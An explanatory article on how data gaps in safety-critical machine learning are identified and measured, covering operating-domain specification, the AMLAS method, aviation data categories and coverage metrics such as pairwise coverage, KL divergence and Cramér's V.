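# How data gaps in AI development are found, recorded and assessed

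## What counts as a data gap

A data gap is a condition that an AI system will or may encounter in use but that its data omit, cover thinly or describe unreliably. A condition is anything that could change what the system receives or what the right answer is, such as rain on a camera, a worn bearing, a patient with an unusual illness or a pressure sensor that has begun to read high. Engineers in aviation, road transport, medicine and nuclear power have particular reason to look for data gaps, because their models may read sensors directly and a wrong output can injure someone.

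### How examples become behaviour

Programmers write the rules that conventional software follows. Nobody writes the rules of a machine-learning model. In supervised learning, a common arrangement for sensor data, developers collect examples, each of which pairs an input (a second of vibration readings, say) with a label that gives the right answer ("faulty bearing"). The model itself is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes those numbers until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, set out the standard form. Given N examples, a model f, and a loss L that measures how wrong an output is, training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss:

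(1/N) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th input and yᵢ its label. A condition with no examples adds no terms to the sum, so training does not directly shape how the model handles it. A condition with 40 of 10,000 examples supplies 0.4 per cent of the terms, so getting all of them wrong adds little to the average. The model still returns an output in both cases. For an unfamiliar condition, that output depends on what the model learned from other conditions, and it may look just like a sound one.

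The examples developers use for this fitting make up the training set. A model can memorise these examples, so a low loss on them is little evidence that it will do well on new ones. Developers therefore hold back a test set from training and count the model's errors on it. Many also keep a third portion, the validation set, for choosing between versions of the model. The test score is a fair estimate of performance in use only if the test examples are drawn independently from the same mix of situations the system will meet.

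### Why a random split hides gaps

Developers often create the training and test sets by splitting one dataset. Suppose they record a machine for a week, cut the recording into short segments and randomly assign each segment to training or testing. Every test segment will then closely resemble some training segments, which were recorded from the same machine with the same sensors in much the same surroundings.

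One result is a score that is too high, as Vieira and colleagues show with 48 simulated bearings, half of them faulty. Three features of the data weakly indicated a fault, and each bearing also had a strong feature that identified it. The best possible accuracy from the fault features alone was 90.3 per cent. On a random split, where the test samples came from bearings in the training set, a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) scored higher than that because it could also use the identifying features. On new bearings, a small decision tree did better than the logistic regression once the training set included four or more bearings, so a developer who relied on the random split would have picked the wrong model.

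Results from real recordings also support this. In earlier studies, accuracy fell from near 100 per cent to around 40–60 per cent once the training and test sets no longer shared bearings. Vieira and colleagues point out that part of that fall could come from having fewer bearings to train on. Their own experiments avoid this problem by keeping the trained model fixed and changing only the test set. Researchers still use splits that can put the same bearing in both sets. Of 18 bearing papers from 2025 that Vieira and colleagues examined, eight split the data at random, nine split it by an operating condition such as load (which can leave the same bearing on both sides), and one gave no method. Five of the 18 reported 100 per cent accuracy. The sample is small and partly hand-picked, though earlier reviews of the field found faulty splits in over 90 per cent of papers.

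Keeping each bearing on one side of the split removes this inflation, but the test still cannot measure errors in conditions that the whole recording lacks. The error rate in use is the average of the error rates in each condition, weighted by each condition's share of operating time. A test score is the same kind of average, weighted by each condition's share of the test set. If a condition is missing from the test set, the model's error rate in that condition does not affect the score. For example, if the test set has no data from drifted sensors, but sensors are drifted for 2 per cent of operating time and the model is wrong half of that time, the test misses errors that add one percentage point to the error rate in use.

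*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's nuclear regulator, describes the same limit for nuclear plant. According to the report, a test on partitioned data can provide evidence that a model fits its data, but it "will not identify any systematic deficiencies" that the training and test sets share. To find those, someone has to compare the data with the operation itself.

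### Training data as requirements

Safety engineers call the standard for that comparison the requirements. In conventional safety software, they start from what the whole system must do, derive high-level requirements (what the software must achieve), and break those down into low-level requirements precise enough for a programmer to turn into code. Banks and Ashmore (2019), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, observe in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* that nobody writes low-level requirements for a trained model. The training data, together with the learning algorithm and the structure of the model, determine its behaviour. They therefore treat the training data as an abstract form of the low-level requirements.

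On this view, a data gap resembles a missing requirement. Developers have not specified in the data what the system should do in some condition, and nothing else shapes its behaviour there. Banks and Ashmore adapt the checks that the aviation software standard DO-178C applies to low-level requirements into nine areas where developers need confidence in the data. They use the example of a fictional detector that decides from four sensor inputs whether an unmanned aircraft has landed on a rough strip. Three of the nine areas bear directly on gaps. Sufficiency includes looking for sparse regions in the data. If the team could fly only in certain weather, for example, the operator may have to restrict the aircraft to that weather until more data arrive. Robustness requires examples of failed sensors, such as an altimeter that reads 100 feet while every other instrument indicates a landing. Self-consistency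 concerns contradictory examples, as when a very smooth landing in the wet produces the same signals as flight but is labelled "landing".

The comparison is limited because a reviewer can go through a list of written requirements and notice that one is missing, but data come with no such list. Banks and Ashmore concede that direct verification may not be possible, and their short position paper claims only that the nine areas are necessary. In practice the specification is often missing too. Four practitioners interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) described a lack of guidelines and processes for selecting training data, and unclear design domains also came up in the interviews.

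### Three kinds of gap

A useful working definition sorts data gaps by what the data set holds. An absent condition has no examples. An under-represented condition has some, but too few independent ones to train on or to support a claim about performance. A poorly understood condition has examples, possibly plenty, but their labels, causes or effect on the model are uncertain. No published standard appears to use exactly this division, and the EU AI Act refers to data gaps without sorting them this way. The closest wording is in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026), which reports interviews with 16 practitioners, most of them in the car industry. It describes situations that are "rare, underrepresented, or structurally absent", which covers absence and scarcity but not poor understanding.

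"Structurally absent" describes a gap that more collection of the same kind will never fill. A product owner who works on vehicle-fleet data gave Gopinath and colleagues the example of crash records. The most violent crashes destroy the recording hardware inside the vehicle, so a team can study 10,000 crashes and still lack the worst tenth, which the product owner said includes 95 per cent of the fatal accidents. These figures are the product owner's illustration, and the study did not measure them.

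For under-represented conditions, the independence of the examples matters most. One of the bearing data sets that Vieira and colleagues use yields up to 240 test segments from 24 underlying signals. Many of the segments were nearly alike and received nearly the same score from the model, so the 240 segments contained far less information than 240 independent ones would. A data set can also contain a rare event as often as it happens in operation and still have too few examples of it. For this reason, Adelard suggests that the training data for a leak monitor might deliberately over-represent different types of leak.

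Poor understanding often begins with unclear categories. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, ask whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Developers have to decide what the system should do when it encounters such a person, because more pictures would not settle the question.

### A gap exists only relative to a use

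*Sufficiency of training data*, by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, gives the example of a data set of German road signs, which would not be relevant to a system for British roads. The same data set could serve a system for German roads without any change.

A less obvious gap appears in the widely used bearing recordings from Case Western Reserve University, where Vieira and colleagues work with 18 faulty bearings and only two healthy ones. Researchers who only want to classify faults that have already been detected can leave out the healthy recordings, as one earlier study did. But detecting faults requires training on one healthy bearing and testing on the other, and one bearing cannot show how much healthy bearings vary.

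The intended use also has to include conditions in which something goes wrong. Under guidance from the University of York, data should sufficiently cover all operating scenarios in the defined operating environment. The stated set of conditions in which a system should work is called its operating domain, or operational design domain (ODD). Ashmore and colleagues distinguish inputs produced by the environment, such as an image with a fly on the camera lens, from inputs produced by a failure elsewhere in the system, such as an image taken through a cracked lens. Complete data would cover both, but the set of conditions has to be limited. For their landing detector, Banks and Ashmore think it reasonable to expect data on the failure of any one of the four inputs, but not on three failing together. Where to set the limit is a judgement about risk, and operators have to keep the system out of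 conditions that developers have knowingly excluded from the intended use.

### Missing values, wrong labels and social bias

A missing value is an empty cell in a row that exists, such as a patient's record with no blood-sugar reading for Tuesday night. Statisticians have many ways to fill such cells from the rest of the table. A data gap may leave no cell to fill, because the whole row is absent. In *Moving beyond the empty cell*, El Mir, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) call this "invisible" missing data. Their example is Black patients in the United States whose hearts stop outside hospital. These patients are less likely to receive resuscitation and transport to a medical facility, so many never enter the records a hospital would use to train a survival model.

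Missing values become a data gap when they are concentrated in particular circumstances. El Mir and colleagues cite an analysis of American intensive-care records in which staff measured blood sugar 8 per cent more often in patients who spoke English than in those who did not. The confidence interval runs from 1 to 15 per cent, so the difference may be slight, but the explanation they propose is that a night nurse would need to find an interpreter, which would leave less data on patients who don't speak English at night. Such cases cannot establish their broader claim that health data are essentially never missing at random.

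A wrong label is an error in a single example, and it can be corrected if the right answer is knowable. An engineer told Gopinath and colleagues that a team looks for such errors by training a model, running it over all the data and re-examining any sequence with an unusually high loss. The method is partly circular because the model learned from labels of the same kind. A correct label in a rare condition can also produce a high loss, so discarding such examples as mistakes would widen a gap. Label errors are a gap of the poorly understood kind when they cluster in one condition, or when nobody can say which label is right.

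Ashmore and colleagues define social bias as systematic error that ends in unfair advantage for a privileged class of users. Such bias can arise without a data gap, for instance when ample data faithfully record unfair decisions, and many gaps involve no social bias. Pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through the skin, are a case of both. El Mir and colleagues report that the devices are much less accurate on heavily pigmented skin and that falsely high readings have led to under-treatment. A data set of these readings may have no empty cells and still have a gap, because the condition is present but poorly understood, and the harm falls on one group.

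### An invented example: a leak detector

In an invented case, an industrial plant has a model that reads its sensors in one-minute windows and marks each window "leak" or "no leak". The developers test it on 10,000 windows from the same recording as the training set. Forty of these windows show a leak, and they come from 5 separate leaks. No window includes a drifted pressure sensor, one whose readings change gradually while the true pressure stays the same. After the recording ended, the plant replaced one of its pump models. Two engineers disagree on the labels of 200 windows, all from periods of rapid load change.

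Leaks are an under-represented condition. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 9,960 of the 10,000 windows, or 99.6 per cent. The other 40 windows come from only 5 leaks. Consecutive minutes of one leak look much alike, so the number of leaks matters more than the number of windows. Even if a detector caught all 5, its true miss rate could still lie anywhere in a wide range.

Sensor drift is an absent condition. The training windows come from the same recording, so they probably lack it too, and a detector could get a perfect test score and still fail whenever a sensor ages. The new pump is also absent, but even a more careful recording could not have captured it. If its pressure signals resemble the old pump's, the old examples may be good enough, but nobody can know that until someone measures them.

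The load changes are poorly understood, although 200 windows provide enough examples. Adding another 200 would create more disagreement until the engineers settle what a leak looks like while the load is changing. There are five times as many disputed windows as leak windows, so settling the disagreement could change the number of leaks counted. If none of the 5 leaks happened during a load change, the test set has no example of the two together, even though it contains examples of each.

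## Listing the conditions the data should cover

The leak detector example came with a list of what happens at the plant, so the gaps in its data were easy to name. A real development team has to write that list before it can compare its data against it. Teams usually start from the intended use and the operating domain. They then work out which errors could hurt someone, which features of the surroundings make those errors more likely, and how widely each feature can vary. Finally, they write data requirements that state which examples the data must contain across those ranges.

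*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) contains the first published version of a method that takes this approach. A later journal article, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to a detector that finds stop signs in video from a self-driving car's camera.

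### From hazards to a table of features

Paterson and colleagues begin with the dangers of a car detecting road signs wrongly. If it misses a stop sign, it may enter a junction at speed. If it brakes for a sign that does not exist, another vehicle may run into the back of it. The same could happen if it misplaces a real sign, for example by applying a motorway exit sign to the main carriageway. They then consider the car's speed, its braking and the number of video frames in which each sign appears, and derive three safety requirements. The detector must find a stop sign on the planned path in 95 per cent of frames when the car is within 80 metres of it. The probability of reporting a sign that does not exist must be below 1 per cent in each frame. The detector must also place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

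The next step turns these requirements into something developers can measure on a model. In the example, the detector's mean average precision, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and placement errors, must be at least 0.90. A separate robustness requirement says that the score must stay at that level as conditions vary. To define those conditions, the developers and domain experts list the features that they know or expect to affect the detector, and agree on a range for each one:

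| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage | none, minor, severe |

Each row is in the table because it describes a condition that could create a hazard. Heavy rain, for example, could make the detector miss a sign. A reviewer can find missing rows by asking what else could have that effect, and might notice that none of the six describes the condition of the camera. The values also need clearer definitions before anyone can count examples. Two people could disagree about whether an image shows medium or high rain unless the team sets a rainfall rate or agrees on reference images.

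### Four properties and a shortage of heavy rain

AMLAS groups data requirements under four properties: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Relevance is how well the data match the operating environment and the system's hardware. In the stop-sign example, the images must be representative of those from the vehicle's camera and show only signs found on UK roads. The images were taken with a different camera and in Germany, so the team has to remove signs that UK roads do not have. Removing them does not add any UK signs that German roads lack.

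Accuracy covers errors from collecting, processing and labelling the data. Each labeller must draw a box around the whole stop sign, even when something hides part of it. The team trains its labellers and checks a random sample of their boxes.

Balance concerns the number of examples in each class, and the requirement here is an equal number for every sign in the Highway Code. Some wildlife warning signs turn out to be scarce, so the team merges them into one class and discards surplus speed-limit signs. This evens out the counts, but a detector trained on this data cannot tell the merged signs apart. The dataset still does not meet the original requirement for each sign.

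Completeness is the property closest to the idea of a data gap. Data are complete if they contain the listed features for all the classes. The example requires samples for "each viable combination" of the features in the table, which has 1,728 combinations before impossible ones are removed. To check completeness, the team records the level of rain, fog, glare and so on in each image and looks at how the images are distributed. It finds too few images with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones.

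Paterson and colleagues describe the example as illustrative and do not report a measured deployment. They don't say how many images showed heavy rain or how many would have been enough. The example therefore shows how the procedure works, but not how often it finds real gaps or whether synthetic rain repairs them. It does show that the list has to come first, because a team that had recorded only "rain" or "no rain" could have had plenty of wet images without noticing that nearly all of them showed drizzle.

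The list also guides the choice of verification data, which a team keeps out of development and uses to check the finished model. Paterson and colleagues recommend weighting these data towards realistic cases likely to cause trouble, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. The data do not need to be balanced or complete. If the model fails in some condition, the developers can revise the robustness requirements and collect more data.

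### Recording what the team leaves out

Every extra feature multiplies the number of combinations, so a team cannot keep adding rows. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) deal with this problem for a lane detector on an American highway by arranging the operating domain as a tree of attributes, with branches for scenery, environmental conditions and moving objects. They tag each attribute as fixed or variable, and as relevant or irrelevant to the model.

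The team then builds the domain in parts. It might start with a sunny highway, add a rainy one and merge the two, and continue until the parts together cover everything relevant to the model. Machine-learning engineers, safety engineers and domain specialists decide together what counts as relevant. In the case study, road surface quality belongs on the list because it affects how well the detector finds lane markings, while ambient temperature may not. Excluded attributes stay in the tree with a tag, so a later reviewer can tell that the team left them out deliberately rather than by oversight.

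Shahbeigi and colleagues expect new attributes to emerge as the parts accumulate, and the team must then update both the tree and the requirements. In their case study, they work out performance requirements for one part of the domain and leave requirements for the data set to future work. Their approach is a sensible way to keep the list, but they have not yet tested whether the list exposes gaps in real data.

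### Six categories of operational data

Leaving out temperature may be harmless for a lane detector, but it causes an error in an aviation example in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. Kaakai, Adibhatla and their two co-authors worked at Thales, Rockdale Systems, NASA's Ames Research Center (through the contractor KBR) and Airbus, and they meant their categories to feed into a joint American and European industry standard for AI in aircraft.

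One example is a model that assists during take-off. Its specified domain has two parameters: airspeed from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and altitude from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little data on take-offs from below sea level to train a model, so the designers restrict the model to sea level and above, and the surrounding system has to handle lower take-offs. Writing down the altitude range first let the designers see the gap and set this limit.

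Kaakai and colleagues then sort the data that such a model could meet in operation into six categories. Each one calls for different work from the developer:

| Category | Meaning | Take-off example | Work for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data inside the domain, away from its limits | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet | Show that the model handles new examples correctly; monitor for drift and for regions where it performs poorly |
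| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at a valid limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level | Show correct behaviour at the limit; add examples if needed; monitor extreme values |
| Corner case | Several parameters at their limits together | Feasible: Mach 0.4 at sea level. Infeasible: Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways | Treat feasible cases like edge cases; keep infeasible ones out of the domain and the training data |
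| Outlier | Data outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet | Keep it out of training; detect it in use and switch to another function; check whether the domain should have included it |
| Inlier | Data that an error has moved into the domain | An altitude of 20,000 feet that a scaling error turns into 2,000 | Control units and scaling during data preparation; cross-check against independent inputs |
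| Novelty | Data inside the listed ranges only because the list lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air | Search thoroughly for missing parameters; limit the model's outputs |

The formal definition of a corner case requires only "at least one" parameter at its limit, so it would also include every edge case. The table follows the examples, which all have two parameters at their limits.

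Outliers and novelty data can both reveal a fault in the list. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the model's developers would find these aircraft among the outliers. They would have to either exclude cargo aircraft from the intended use or raise the upper airspeed limit and collect data to match. This mistake is fairly easy to catch, because a simple range check will flag the airspeed.

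Novelty data pass the range check. In the example, the model gives an aircraft at 14,000 feet and Mach 0.3 the response suited to Mach 0.225, because the domain covers only airspeed and altitude, not air temperature. Kaakai and colleagues note that monitoring may be unable to detect such data. To recognise them, a monitor would need the missing parameter, which is not on the list. A limit on the model's output may catch some of the resulting errors, but only those that produce an implausible value. The main protection is to find the missing parameter during development.

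To prompt that search, they divide parameters into three groups: environmental (such as weather), operational (such as speed) and system health (such as worn parts or failed sensors). All six features in the stop-sign table are environmental, so a team that worked through the groups would probably have asked about the camera. Kaakai and colleagues offer their developer actions as examples and do not claim the list is complete. Support for the scheme came mainly from agreement within an industry committee and from early use on projects such as collision avoidance. That support is better evidence of what aviation engineers consider reasonable than of how many missing parameters the scheme uncovers.

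### Deriving the operating domain from data

Experts find it particularly hard to write down how parameters depend on one another, such as how landing speed depends on weather and visibility. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center propose collecting data first and deriving the operating domain from that data.

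Their method treats each recorded condition as a point, with one coordinate for each parameter. Every point that belongs to the domain becomes an anchor. Around each anchor, a function called a kernel gives a score of 1 at the anchor itself and falls towards 0 with distance:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

Here x is the condition in question, xᵢ is the i-th anchor, and Σᵢ sets how quickly the score falls along each parameter. Anchors with close neighbours get wide kernels and isolated anchors get narrow ones, so a single odd record does not add a large region to the domain. The method then combines the scores from all the anchors:

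α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

Suppose two anchors give a condition scores of 0.6 and 0.5, and all the others are too far away to affect the result. The combined score is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. The condition counts as inside the domain if this score reaches a threshold. Developers use held-back records to set the threshold so that the method wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar future records. If they also have records known to lie outside the domain, the method shrinks the most influential kernels until all those records score below a fixed limit.

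Christensen and colleagues tried the method on artificial domains and on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The aircraft system's operating domain already had a specification, so they could compare the method's results with it. The method used 622,110 anchors for the part of the system that handles vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for the part that handles horizontal ones. They tested it on a million generated conditions, half spread evenly across slightly more than the specified ranges and half placed near anchors. Over 99 per cent of the conditions that the method classified as inside the domain were inside it, compared with 79 per cent of all test conditions for the vertical part and 74 per cent for the horizontal part.

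The method missed valid conditions much more often than it included invalid ones. With the threshold set to exclude 10 per cent of valid records, it recognised only 59 per cent of the valid vertical conditions and 46 per cent of the valid horizontal ones. The 10 per cent target applies to future records that resemble those already collected, but the test conditions came from the whole specified domain, including large parts that the recorded flights had never covered.

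These unvisited regions were found only because a separate specification existed. Without one, they would have fallen outside the derived domain, and the data would have appeared to cover everything. A list drawn from data therefore cannot by itself show what the data lack. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived domain excludes valid conditions missing from the data and includes any unsafe conditions present in them. They intend the method to support expert judgement, with the derived domain as one piece of evidence in a wider safety case.

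The derived domain is more useful for comparison with a written one. If the experts' domain includes a region that the derived domain leaves out, the team has found a possible gap. If the data include valid conditions that the experts left out, such as fast cargo take-offs, the written list needs correcting. The method can also find holes in the middle of the data. In one test, the researchers removed a region from the vertical data, and the method still accepted 4 per cent of the points from that region as valid. This fell to 0.6 per cent when the method had examples of excluded points. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the data, accepted 55 per cent.

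Even so, the method can use only the parameters that were recorded. If nobody recorded air temperature, the method cannot show that temperature matters.

### Conditions nobody has thought of

The main objection to listing conditions is that nobody can list a condition that nobody has thought of. A team could fill every row of its table and still miss a condition that has no row. Paterson and colleagues accept much of this. They say that a complete set of inputs is not possible for a detector on open roads, and that the completeness of operating domains is still being researched.

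Hazard analysis reduces how much the team has to imagine, because there are fewer dangerous errors than causes of them. A stop-sign detector can miss a sign, invent one or put one in the wrong place, and engineers can guard against each error without knowing everything that might cause it. In the lane-detection study, Shahbeigi and colleagues allow the car's estimated position in the lane to be badly wrong for at most 143 consecutive video frames, whether the cause is rain, worn paint or something nobody listed. Hazard analysis helps less with completing the data than with protecting the system, because knowing that a missed sign is dangerous does not tell developers which images to collect.

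The list of hazards can also be incomplete. Paterson and colleagues report that when a decision-support system for prostate cancer went into clinical trials and use, hazardous conditions emerged that the team had not identified during design. In one, the system correctly classified a case as positive but marked too little on the tissue map. The discovery led the team to reassess its original hazard analysis.

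Cases like this are the best argument for keeping incident records, since they can reveal conditions that no designer imagined. They can do this only after a system has encountered the condition and someone has noticed and recorded it. A product owner told Gopinath and colleagues about crashes violent enough to destroy a vehicle's recorder, which would never appear in such records. A new project can still learn from older ones, so the stop-sign detector's team adds combinations of features that are known to have caused problems for earlier automated vehicles.

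Expert elicitation, the structured questioning of people who know the work, can identify conditions that developers would miss. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* recommends involving clinicians from the first stage of AMLAS, where they can help describe the operating environment. In healthcare, this environment is the clinical pathway, the sequence of care a patient goes through, which a developer working from scans may know little about. Clinicians also helped define unsafe treatment scenarios for AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for sepsis. Experts can still miss the same conditions as each other, particularly if they all trained or worked in similar places. Neither Paterson and colleagues nor Shahbeigi and colleagues measure how many relevant conditions their experts overlook.

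The car industry's standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that can arise even when no component has failed, such as when a sensor system cannot correctly perceive its surroundings. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or not. According to the engineering-software company Ansys, the aim is to reduce the number of unknown and unsafe situations, especially by turning unknown scenarios into known ones.

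ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft that preceded the standard, applies the same division to shortcomings in the specification, which may be known or unknown at any given time. Its example is a vehicle that cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification has gaps.

Engineers can stage a known hazardous scenario and test the vehicle's response. They cannot do this for unknown hazardous scenarios, so the standard has a separate clause on evaluating the risk that remains from them. The draft's examples of validation include long-term vehicle tests and simulation. If a fleet drives far enough under realistic conditions, the rate of dangerous events gives some indication of the total risk, including risk from causes nobody listed. The 2022 edition added a clause on the period after customers start using the function, when monitoring can reveal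 further scenarios.

This is the strongest of the replies because a team can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable while admitting that it does not know every condition. The argument depends on testing in the same mix of conditions that the system will meet in use. Developers also cannot learn what their data lack from an acceptable accident rate. If every test of the take-off model happened in cool air, they would not discover from more tests of the same kind that air temperature was missing from the list.

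## Measuring how well the data cover those conditions

Once a team has its list of conditions, it can label each record with the ones it contains and count how often each appears. The simplest measures show how much of a single condition's range the records span and how fully they fill it. Others count combinations of conditions, or compare the mix of conditions in the data with the mix the team expects in use.

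### Range and bins

To measure range use, a team subtracts the lowest recorded value from the highest and divides the result by the width of the range in the operating domain. If a domain includes air temperatures from −20 °C to 40 °C and the records run from −5 °C to 34 °C, the records span 39 of the 60 degrees, or 65 per cent. The team has no data for the coldest 15 degrees or the hottest six.

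Range use, the span of the records divided by the span of the domain, can easily overstate coverage. Two records, one at each end of the domain, give 100 per cent even if there are none in between. The figure can also exceed 100 per cent when records fall outside the domain. If the domain covers the last 40 seconds before a possible collision and the records run from 100 seconds to 20 seconds before it, range use is 200 per cent, but there are no data for the last 20 seconds, which are half of the domain.

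Dividing the range into bins and counting how many contain a record reveals gaps in the middle, but the result depends on the width of the bins. The temperature records above could fill all three bins if each were 20 degrees wide, but would leave at least four of 12 empty if each were 5 degrees wide. A team could therefore hide a gap by merging an empty bin with a full one, so it should set the widths beforehand and give a reason for them, such as the smallest change likely to affect the model. Very narrow bins exaggerate the gaps, because some will be empty by chance.

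### Combinations of conditions

Data can fill every bin for rain and every bin for light and still include no rainy nights. The stop-sign table has three features with four levels each and three features with three levels each, which makes 1,728 full combinations (4³ × 3³). Few teams could collect good examples of them all.

Pairwise coverage is a common compromise. It is the share of all pairs of values, taken from two different features, that occur together in at least one record. Heavy rain with darkness is one such pair. The stop-sign table has 183:

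| Features paired | Number of pairings | Pairs of values in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four levels with four levels | 3 | 16 | 48 |
| Four levels with three levels | 9 | 12 | 108 |
| Three levels with three levels | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| All | 15 | | 183 |

Every image has one value for each of the six features, so it covers 15 pairs of values. About 20 well-chosen images could cover all 183 pairs, but almost 99 per cent of the combinations of all six values would have no example. This is a reasonable tradeoff if the model's failures come from one or two conditions at a time.

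Pair coverage is a poor measure if failures depend on three conditions occurring together. Suppose a simpler table has only rain or no rain, day or night, and a clear or obscured sign. Four images can cover all 12 pairs of values by showing a clear sign on a dry day, a clear sign on a rainy night, an obscured sign on a rainy day and an obscured sign on a dry night. None of them shows an obscured sign on a rainy night, which may be the hardest case for the detector. A team can count triples instead, but the larger stop-sign table has 847 of them.

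Pairwise coverage can also be high when an important value is missing from the table. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, trained a model to mark railway track in images taken from trains and trams. They used 4,200 images from a public data set for training and 1,000 for testing. The labels covered weather, lighting and objects such as cars, fences and traffic lights, and 712 of the 714 possible pairs were present, or 99.7 per cent. But the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, with none for fog.

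Sahu and Carlan then added synthetic fog to all the test images. The model's mean intersection over union, which measures how closely the areas it marks overlap the correct ones, fell from 57.68 to 43.87 per cent. Random noise, of the kind a poor sensor might produce, cut the score to below 5 per cent.

Sahu and Carlan also tested a stop-sign recogniser on a German data set whose labels did not include snow. The recogniser missed 3.33 per cent of stop signs in the original images and 32.6 per cent after they added synthetic snow. Both experiments show that a model can do much worse in a condition the list leaves out, but not how much worse it would do in real fog or snow, because they used altered versions of existing images instead of new ones.

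Sahu and Carlan acknowledge that even a pair on the list counts as covered if the data set has just one image of it. A data set with 5,000 images of rain by day and one of rain at night would count as fully covering both. They suggest also checking the number of examples of each scenario.

Another of Sahu and Carlan's measures needs no list of conditions. It records which of the model's internal units become active together and identifies patterns that the test images never produce. When they generated stop-sign images to produce the missing patterns, the recogniser missed 98.33 per cent of the signs. However, an artificial image can produce a new pattern without resembling anything on a road. They say developers should check whether artificially created attacks on a model could occur in the operating domain, and the same check seems necessary for these generated images.

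### Distance from a target distribution

To find conditions that are present but too scarce, a team sets a target distribution, which gives the share of records that should fall in each bin, and measures how far the data are from it.

Suppose a team expects 60 per cent of its images to be taken in normal light, 20 per cent in bright light and 20 per cent in darkness. If it collects 1,000 images, with 700 taken in normal light, 200 in bright light and 100 in darkness, it has half the dark images it expected.

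The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the shares bin by bin:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is the target share of bin x and Q(x) is its share of the data. The result is 0 when the two distributions match and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, the example gives:

0.6 log(0.6/0.7) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.2) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.1) = −0.092 + 0 + 0.139 = 0.046

Nearly all the positive part comes from the missing dark images. An empty bin would make the divergence infinite, so the calculation replaces its zero with a tiny share, and the size of that share affects the result. If the same team had 800 images in normal light, 200 in bright light and none in darkness, the divergence would be 2.27 with a substitute share of one in a million and 0.89 with one in a thousand.

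Cramér's V starts from the chi-squared statistic, which compares the number of records in each bin with the expected number:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

V = √(χ² / n)

Here n is the number of records. The expected counts in the example are 600, 200 and 200, so χ² is 100²/600 + 0 + 100²/200 = 66.7, and V is √(66.7/1,000) = 0.26. This form of V compares one set of data with a target, and it can exceed 1, unlike the version statisticians use for tables of two variables.

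Neither number has a natural pass mark. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, propose these ranges:

| Rating | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
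| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

They call the ranges engineering guidance and say that regulators have set no such limits. The two scales do not agree well. In the lighting example, the divergence of 0.046 counts as excellent and the V of 0.26 as moderate, although both describe the same images. A team that looked only at the divergence might not notice that half of its night-time data was missing.

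### A test on simulated near-collisions

Stefani and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, tried these measures on two neural networks that help aircraft avoid each other. One advises the pilot to climb or descend, and the other advises the pilot to turn. The data came from earlier simulations of random encounters, which began about 55 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. At about 30 seconds, the simulated aircraft automatically followed the network's advice. The simulations produced 1.97 million rows of data for each system.

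Their procedure for choosing a target distribution starts with real operational data. If there are none, the team turns to a representative simulation, then to an assumption based on physics, and then to expert knowledge or industry standards. If a parameter has no usable source, the team flags it for further investigation. The team also records each target's source and the reason for choosing it.

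In this study, the targets came from expert knowledge and engineering assumptions because collecting operational data or running new simulations would have taken too long. Some of the assumptions are easy to defend. Time to closest approach, for example, decreases steadily, so records taken at regular intervals should be spread evenly across its range. The study assumed a normal distribution for the aircraft's own climb or descent rate because aircraft fly at extreme rates less often than at moderate ones. That is plausible for ordinary flight but less so for an aircraft avoiding a collision.

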